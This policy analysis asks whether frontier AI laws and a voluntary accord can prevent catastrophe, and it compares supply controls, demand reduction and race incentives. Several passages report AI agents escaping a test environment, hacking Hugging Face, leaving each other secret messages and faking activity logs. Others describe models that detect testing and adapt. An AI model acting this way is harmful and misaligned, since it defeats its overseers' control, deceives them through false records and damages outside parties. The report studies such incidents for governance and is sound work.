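# Is regulating AI enough to prevent catastrophe? Limiting dangerous systems and reducing the pressure to build them

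## Defining the question and the two strategies

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding public rules on how people develop, test, release or use AI systems, with penalties for violations. A growing share of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. California and the European Union have both passed laws about such models, and the United States restricts exports of the specialised chips that developers need to train and run them. These measures are partly meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer stop.

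People disagree about whether rules can prevent an AI catastrophe. The companies and states that build advanced AI gain from building it quickly, and a rule can forbid an act without reducing that gain. One strategy is to limit the supply or deployment of dangerous systems. Another is to weaken the reasons for building them quickly. Judging whether a given set of rules is enough requires first defining "enough" and then distinguishing between the two strategies.

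### What would count as enough

In this report, a catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or the collapse of essential systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a lower threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act's text in the legal archive AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and therefore most of what the US armed forces might do with AI. This exclusion is unsurprising in a state law, but it means that an assessment of the act based only on its own definition would leave out war.

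Rules are enough if they make a specified catastrophe unlikely to come from any developer capable of causing it, for as long as the danger lasts.

There is no agreed probability below which a catastrophe counts as "unlikely". Two readers can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it is enough, because one accepts a one per cent chance of catastrophe per decade and the other accepts only one in a million. Anyone who calls a set of rules adequate should therefore say which outcome they mean and roughly what chance of it they would accept, so that a disagreement about values isn't mistaken for one about the law.

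The requirement to cover all capable developers exists because each one adds to the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which several research groups have an AI system that could speed up biology but could also help someone make a weapon. If one group judges the benefits greater and publishes the system, the others' caution makes no difference, so the least risk-averse group may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent five per cent chance of such a release, the chance of at least one release would be about 40 per cent. Real developers watch and copy one another, so their choices are not independent, but a rule that binds only eight of the ten still leaves much of the danger in place.

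SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature noted that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. National borders limit regulation more than these thresholds do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on "capability restraint", treats domestic regulation as doubtful and restraint between countries as more doubtful still.

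Readers most easily forget the question of how long controls stay effective. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after someone first demonstrates a dangerous capability. As hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, and knowledge spreads, the cost of reproducing the capability falls. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even when the policy stays the same. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds a distinction that affects how legislators write thresholds. Someone who wants to follow the most advanced systems can watch the few largest and most expensive ones. Someone who fears a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, has to restrict that level long after it has stopped being advanced. A law that tracks only the most advanced systems will stop covering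 older ones that are still dangerous. The warning sign is a growing number of actors who can reach the dangerous level and whom the regulator cannot check.

A good rule can also come too late, after the danger has begun. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that this depends on how they get involved and how soon.

### Three routes to catastrophe

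AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it, or if states fight over it. A rule that prevents one of these may do nothing about the others.

In misuse, a person or group uses an AI system to do great harm, either on purpose or through recklessness. The standard example is help with a biological weapon. This risk depends on who has access to the system.

In loss of control, the system itself pursues goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why this is hard to rule out by inspection. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for what it does, but why the system does it remains largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. Frontier systems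 can also often detect when someone is testing them, and they sometimes adapt their behaviour. A required test is therefore weaker evidence about loss of control than about misuse, where the examiner mostly needs to know what the system can do.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI race could lead to conflict between states, even without a malicious user or a disobedient machine. Automated warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides may each believe that they would win. And a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may consider striking first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, though they think that clear evidence of runaway progress on the other side could make either more willing to do so. Because the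 danger comes partly from what each government believes about the other, it could remain even if every developer in the world ran safety tests.

Other authors cut the subject differently. Hendrycks and colleagues list competitive racing and organisational accidents as sources of risk in their own right; here they count as causes that can push events down any of the three routes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name the three routes and add a fourth outcome, the lasting entrenchment of a harmful order such as a global authoritarian regime. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development, and they rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they contain:

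| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Misuse | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and dominate its development | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Mid |
| States hold each other back by threats of sabotage | Low | Mid | High |

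These ratings are the judgements of two authors with a declared preference, and a reader may well doubt that the joint halt deserves favourable ratings on every risk. For the other options, how the ratings vary between risks is more useful than any single rating. A US government project would look like a success to someone who considered only terrorism, because it would keep powerful models away from terrorists and so reduce misuse. But the project would also be a race, so the risks of war and of losing control would stay high.

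### Where a rule can act

Rules can apply at any of the stages an AI system passes through before it can affect the world. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, distinguishes hardware and algorithms, training, deployment and usage. Internal use should be a separate stage between training and release, because a developer can use a model inside the company before anyone outside has access to it.

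In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

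The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training, which the European Commission says is meant to capture the most advanced models. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, but does not forbid the training.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

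**Release.** The same act requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new frontier model available to third parties.

Several states have pledged that, however they use AI, humans will keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Unlike regulation, these pledges carry no penalties, and Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that every nuclear power would honour them. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

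People disagree about which end of this sequence matters most. PauseAI argues for the early end. Rules on usage depend on the good behaviour of perhaps millions of users. Rules on deployment depend on far fewer developers, but they still permit a dangerous training run, which may lead to leaks and accidents. Controlling hardware makes such a run difficult. Similarly, the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes safety testing before deployment as necessary but not sufficient, partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment.

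Sytsma comes close to the opposite conclusion for the long run, arguing that if models inevitably become cheap, governments should use the time gained from export controls to guard the other inputs needed to turn a model's ability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after models stop being scarce.

Separating the routes resolves much of the conflict. Sytsma's argument concerns misuse, in which untrustworthy actors get hold of a capability but a later barrier can still catch them. It gives little reason for confidence about a system that escapes control inside the company that trained it, because that company already has the model and the computers. Judging a rule therefore requires knowing at which stage it applies and whether the harm in question would have to pass through that stage; a rule on release, for example, does not cover a model that its developer never releases.

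### Mitigation and curbing demand

From here on, mitigation means limiting the supply or deployment of dangerous AI systems, including the supply of chips needed to build them. Curbing demand means weakening companies' and states' reasons for building more capable AI quickly. "Demand" here refers to the builders' demand, and the public's demand for chatbots matters only as one of the things that make building quickly worthwhile.

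The word "mitigation" often has a much wider meaning, that of any reduction of harm. SB 53 uses it that way in requiring protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", as does the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction". The wide sense can even include curbing demand, the supposed opposite of mitigation. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the nuclear policy scholar Scott Kemp argues that where threats from abroad drive a government towards the bomb, the task is to "mitigate those threats". A reader of AI policy therefore can't tell from the heading "mitigations" whether a list includes measures to curb demand. If every item is a test, a filter or a lock, the list does not address anyone's reasons for hurrying.

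In Sytsma's framework, an actor acquires a capability when its value, *V*, exceeds the cost of acquiring it, *C*. A chip restriction raises *C*, while a measure against demand lowers *V*. Because *C* tends to fall, a fixed restriction becomes less effective over time, whereas a reduction in *V* lasts as long as whatever caused it. (If *C* falls close to zero, even a small *V* is enough.) The strategies can overlap. A developer that expects a release ban to last has less reason to train a model it cannot sell, so a limit on deployment also lowers *V* slightly. Regulation can serve either strategy. For example, PauseAI notes that legal liability can make developers reconsider whether to train or deploy a model.

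Nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, has a similar and much older division. In a commentary on Kemp's work, Jenkins defines supply-side measures as attempts to restrict the availability of certain technologies, and the demand side as the calculations of national interest behind a decision to acquire the bomb. Specialists in the United States have argued over the balance between the two since 1945.

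Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued against relying on supply controls. The basic gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, dates from the 1960s, and Kemp concluded from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could by then build one without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp therefore thought policy would have to turn towards motives, or what the paper's summary calls "the demand for nuclear weapons". Jenkins stresses that Kemp did not want to abolish controls, which still slow and hinder a would-be nuclear state. Carl Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk*, considers both supply and demand. He writes that safeguards and the threat of sanctions made a weapon harder and riskier to pursue, while alliances reduced its benefit by providing security another way.

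The division between supply and demand also applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the scarce input that a regime can control, and some insist that any strategy must also address what states want. But many critics object that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Controls on supply will therefore restrict a lot of harmless activity. The problem is probably worse on the demand side, because a country can give up nuclear weapons without changing its hospitals or factories, while a country that slows its AI may have to forgo improvements to both.

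### One company holds back

Suppose that company A trains a model, finds that it gives novices real help in making a pathogen, and decides not to release it. This limits supply by keeping A's model from the public. Company B, a rival, is some months from finishing a model with the same ability. A's decision has not made B's model less profitable. If anything, the customers A disappointed are now waiting for B. A law that bound both companies would stop B too, but B would still have an incentive to seek an exemption or argue that its model falls outside the definition.

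Now suppose that large customers refuse to buy any model without a long outside safety review, so B gains nothing extra by finishing first. B slows down, even though no rule requires it to. But A's model is still on A's servers, where someone might steal it, and a terrorist who wanted a pathogen still wants one just as much. Changing companies' incentives affects what they build next, but it doesn't remove dangerous systems that already exist or deter people who want to cause harm.

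*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the two-company problem. Each of two profit-maximising firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. Once the frontier passes a level called safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap between the frontier and safety widens. A pause by A cannot lower the frontier, and B will move it forward if B keeps developing. The firms may still slow down without any government, because the prospect that both will race later can give each a reason to hold back now. This mechanism works entirely through the firms' motives, and it assumes that disaster ruins both firms alike, which executives who doubt the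 danger will not accept.

Some measures both limit supply and change motives. A treaty is the clearest case. Its prohibitions restrict what the parties may build or sell, and each party that trusts the others to comply has less to fear from going slowly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also included a basic bargain, which Trager (2022) describes in *IAEA Solution* as civilian nuclear technology for states without the bomb in return for their commitment not to pursue one. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz summarises, would also limit supply and change motives. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out.

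The two effects of such a measure can also conflict. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A restriction that sets a rival back two years may also convince it that it can't risk further delay.

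## Checking what present AI rules require and leave open

Five of the six sets of rules compared here are laws. The sixth, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary commitment by six American companies. As of December 2026, the laws of California, the European Union and China are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local points out, which leaves much of the regulation to three state legislatures.

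| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (most capable models) | China's generative AI measures | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | In force since August 2023 | Voluntary |
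| Who is covered | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models in New York | Frontier developers | Providers on the EU market | Providers of services to the mainland public | Six signatories |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No computing threshold | "Frontier models" |
| Stage | Mainly release; some internal use | Same, plus a filing | Same, plus a filing | Mainly release, with earlier notification | Public launch and use | Training and deployment |
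| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | "Without undue delay" | Prompt, for illegal content | None to government |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No general yearly audit; Commission can evaluate | Security assessment for some services | Promised |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of service; fines under other laws | None |
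| Can an authority stop training? | No | No | No | No | Not under these measures | No |
| Can an authority stop release? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Unlike SB 53, the vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 mainly requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company identifies and handles catastrophic risks.

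New York and Illinois copied this design. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes California's and New York's mandatory frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Copying spares companies from writing three different safety plans, but any gap in the shared definitions exists in all three states.

New York's law differs from California's in several ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that office can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. The act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier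 model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, and the office cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The final act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those in the original bill, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* records as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

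Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

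The audit covers only compliance with the act's requirements, one of which is that a developer follow its own framework. If the framework is weak and the company follows it, the auditor has nothing to report except, perhaps, a recommendation about internal controls.

### Europe, China and the White House accord

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American states', and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (the act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models), protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. None of the American states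 has an equivalent power over release. But the duties apply to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for internal processes can fall outside them. The act also excludes military and national security uses.

China's main AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Officials therefore have considerable control over which chatbots reach the Chinese public. But the measures were written largely to control prohibited content, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without being covered by the measures, though the government might have other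 ways to pressure it.

The White House accord covers more of a model's life than any of these laws, at least on paper. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
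2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

All four layers report inside the company. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

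The accord may change little, because the signatories had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. OpenAI had controls meant to isolate its models when, in July 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside auditor could be the accord's useful addition. Illinois will require a similar audit, but a redacted report will go to the state and the public, and a developer that skips the audit can be liable for up to $1 million.

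### A checklist for finding gaps

Checking a law means reading past its list of duties, because even a long list can come with a penalty clause that leaves out half the companies that have those duties, or with a trigger that almost no event will meet. For each common gap, the checklist below gives the provision to look up and a sign, visible to outsiders, that the gap is causing harm.

| Possible gap | What to look up | Sign that the gap matters |
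|---|---|---|
| Uncovered developers | Thresholds, and whether penalties reach everyone with duties | A company below the threshold matches the abilities of those above it |
| Internal use | Whether duties begin before release, and who sees the results | News of an incident with an unreleased model comes from the victim or the press |
| Foreign developers | What ties a developer to the territory, and whom the state could fine | People widely use a foreign model whose maker has published and filed nothing |
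| Slow enforcement | Who can act, and whether they can act before a court rules | The developer launches new products while the inquiry continues |
| The company's own risk assessment | Who sets the danger level, runs the tests and judges the results | No outsider has ever overruled a developer's judgement |

A legislature may leave a gap in one law on purpose for another law to fill, so finding a gap doesn't show that the law is bad. But anyone who relies on that law has to name the other rule that fills the gap.

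### SB 53 from start to finish

California's act is the best of the three state laws to check because it is the only one in force and a serious incident has already tested it.

The act binds anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the act by splitting the work into stages. But in AGORA's copy of the text, the penalty clause applies only to large developers, those above the $500 million revenue line. A new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model, suffer a critical safety incident, fail to report it and owe no civil penalty under that clause. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

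The rules partly cover a company's internal use of its models. A large developer's framework has to address the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The public learns little from the summaries the company sends the state, because they are exempt from public records requests, and the transparency report is required only when a model is released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds a perverse incentive in rules of this kind. If a company must report on its risk assessments but no minimum standard governs them, it can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

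They also expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, since developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own systems. The Hugging Face hack involved an unreleased model, and Hugging Face told the public about the break-in five days before OpenAI explained its part. That is the sign in the checklist's second row.

The definition covers foreign developers, since it doesn't mention where a company is based. But the attorney general has to bring a civil action to obtain a penalty, which would be hard to collect from a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States. The EU asks foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union, which gives the Commission a contact there. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the problem worse because Californians can run them without dealing with the developer.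 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already freely available, many from overseas, and that "we don't fully understand how these models behave".

California sued OpenAI four months after the hack, which is quick for a case of this size but slow for this industry. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The day before the subpoena, OpenAI presented a set of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu reports.

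The suit also exposes a weakness in SB 53 for prosecutors, because the law provides only a fine when a developer breaches its safety duties. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate frontier AI and let Bonta ask a court to order changes at OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Xinhua adds that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

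In an earlier case that did concern SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the act when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A reader can't tell from this whether the state was enforcing the law out of public view or not enforcing it at all.

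SB 53 is weakest on the last item of the checklist, reliance on the company's own judgement. The developer chooses the level of capability that counts as dangerous, tests its model against that level and decides whether its precautions are adequate. The law then requires it to follow the framework it wrote. A developer that promises more therefore has more ways to break the law, which rewards promising less. The framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of outside evaluators, and each transparency report must disclose how far they were involved, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved at all.

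Even the duty to report an incident depends on a contestable judgement about risk. Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face hack with the definition of a "critical safety incident" that all three states share. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
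- this happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour;
- it happened in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met, though they thought the deception could be disputed. They considered the third the hardest to satisfy because the hack caused no injury and limited financial loss. They also object to the definition more broadly, because under it the law requires a report only once someone has concluded that an incident points to a catastrophe, while officials want reports to help them find out whether it does.

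They wrote in July, before much of the evidence was public. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Late that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that there was deception.

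So the act gives California partial and often late information about what the largest developers are doing, but no power to restrain any of them. SB 53 alone is not enough by the standard set earlier, that a specified catastrophe must be unlikely to come from any capable developer. The legislature didn't claim it was enough. According to the act's findings, its purpose is more transparency, and collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

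New York and Illinois will close some of these gaps. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and both let the state reject a developer's proposed timetable for reporting on internal use, whereas California requires only that the proposal be reasonable. Neither changes the definition of an incident, so if the same hack happened in February 2027, OpenAI could still argue in all three states that it had nothing to report.

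### What disclosure can make possible

The best argument for these laws is that they prepare for stronger ones. Amodei, who heads a company that supported all three, makes this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed safety code would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure was a way to collect evidence that could then be used to target later rules.

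The statutes already include some of this preparation. Before 2025, large developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily and could abandon them without legal penalty. SB 53 made it a violation for them to break their own frameworks or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, so that it will still exist if a court or regulator later demands it.

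Whistleblower protection may matter more than the reporting rules, because it avoids their worst defect by applying even when no reportable incident has happened. In California, an employee responsible for handling critical safety risks can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes the employee, and the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections cover only staff who work on such risks, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois law has a similar section, but New York's act does not.

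Audits help prepare for a later licensing system, because a government can't make release depend on passing an inspection until there are inspectors, agreed methods and a right of entry. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows why a legal right of access is worth having. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had access only because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An Illinois auditor will have a statutory right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the audit's narrow purpose limits that right.

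Amodei, a prominent supporter of disclosure laws, now thinks the preparatory stage is over and no longer considers those laws sufficient. The same essay proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the results were bad enough. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, which counts in the proposal's favour, but a company that expects to pass the tests may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

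This argument is weakest on timing, because evidence leads to better rules only if a legislature acts on it, and each round of legislation takes a year or more. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 in 2024 would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". California will have a chance to update it in 2027. If the legislature leaves the definition of an incident unchanged, even after state officials found that a hack did not have to be reported, the case for disclosure as a first step will look much weaker.

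### The sponsors' call for pacing

On 3 September 2026, five legislators who had sponsored the three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace frontier development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe caused by companies rushing to build highly capable AI before solving its safety problems. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The sponsors asked all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the laboratories would negotiate and independent third parties could verify.

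The same statement denies that such a framework would replace "robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only pacing by the companies can work, because it isn't obvious what government action would then add. The sponsors turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, while the laboratories could in principle agree on something within weeks. On that reading, an agreement among companies is the emergency measure, and public rules are still needed to make it last and to bind companies that refuse to join.

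The statement is short and offers no evidence for the word "only". Its authors are also politicians, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with AI safety as a prominent issue. Still, they had good reason to present their own laws as adequate and chose not to. The texts of the laws support them on one point. None of the three limits how fast a developer may go, so a company could meet every deadline, publish every required document and pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it liked. The White House accord, signed less than four weeks later, commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, but none of its four layers of control limits pace either.

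## Testing whether rules hold under competition

A safety rule slows a developer down, and the delay matters more when a rival is close behind. Race dynamics occur when each party speeds up or cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. The test for a set of rules is whether a developer under that pressure would still do better by complying.

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, though neither has reasoned badly, and both serve longer than if they had stayed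 silent. Neither could have reached that better result alone.

### Two developers and one prize

In an invented example, two developers, A and B, share a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, each gets 50. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast developer gets 80 and the careful one 20. Each would lose 100 in a disaster, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is 2 per cent if both are careful, 10 per cent if one is fast, and 20 per cent if both are fast.

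A developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus its expected loss from disaster. If both are careful, each expects 50 − (0.02 × 100) = 48. If only A is fast, A expects 80 − 10 = 70 and B expects 20 − 10 = 10.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 48, B 48 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A is fast** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If A expects B to be careful, going fast raises A's payoff from 48 to 70, a gain of 22. If A expects B to go fast, going fast raises it from 10 to 30, a gain of 20. A therefore goes fast either way, and so does B, for the same reason. Each ends up with 30 instead of 48, and the chance of disaster is ten times as high as if both had been careful.

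If only one developer is fast, the extra 30 it wins comes entirely from its rival's share, so hurrying adds risk without increasing the total prize. Together the developers expect 96 if both are careful and 60 if both are fast.

### What would make care pay

The most obvious remedy is a penalty. Going fast gains a developer at most 22, so an expected penalty above 22 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 88. If the expected penalty is only 15, both developers still go fast and the risk of disaster stays at 20 per cent, although each developer keeps 15 instead of 30. A legislature that judged the law only by the fines collected might wrongly conclude that it was working.

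If a rule with a sufficient penalty binds A but not B, perhaps because B is in another country, A is careful and B is fast. The risk then falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, whereas it would fall to 2 per cent if the rule bound both. This reduction is worthwhile but may not last. A's payoff drops from 30 to 10 while B's rises from 30 to 70, so A has a strong reason to seek the rule's repeal. If a company that once supported a rule asks for relief until its competitors face the same one, this disadvantage is probably why.

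Changing how the prize is split can work without inspections or fines. Suppose a lone fast developer wins only 55 and its careful rival keeps 45. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 55 − 10 = 45, less than the 48 from being careful. Against a fast rival, being careful yields 45 − 10 = 35, while going fast yields 30. Being careful is therefore the better choice in both cases, as long as the lone fast developer's share is below 58.

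A developer's choice also depends on *D*, the amount it believes it would lose in a disaster. Against a careful rival, care is better when 50 − 0.02*D* is greater than 80 − 0.10*D*, which means that *D* must exceed 375. Against a fast rival, 300 is enough. A developer that believes it would lose more than 375, nearly four times the whole prize, will therefore be careful without being told to be. But each developer acts on its own belief. If A puts the loss at 400 and B still puts it at 100, A is careful, B is fast, and the risk is again 10 per cent.

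Penalties and wider coverage are forms of regulation, while a smaller prize for speed and a greater fear of disaster reduce demand. The two approaches also work together. If the fast developer's share falls from 80 to 65, the largest gain from going fast falls from 22 to 7, so an expected penalty just above 7 is enough to deter going fast. A law that is far too weak in a winner-takes-most market could therefore be strong enough where arriving first matters less.

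### One fine beside one company's revenue

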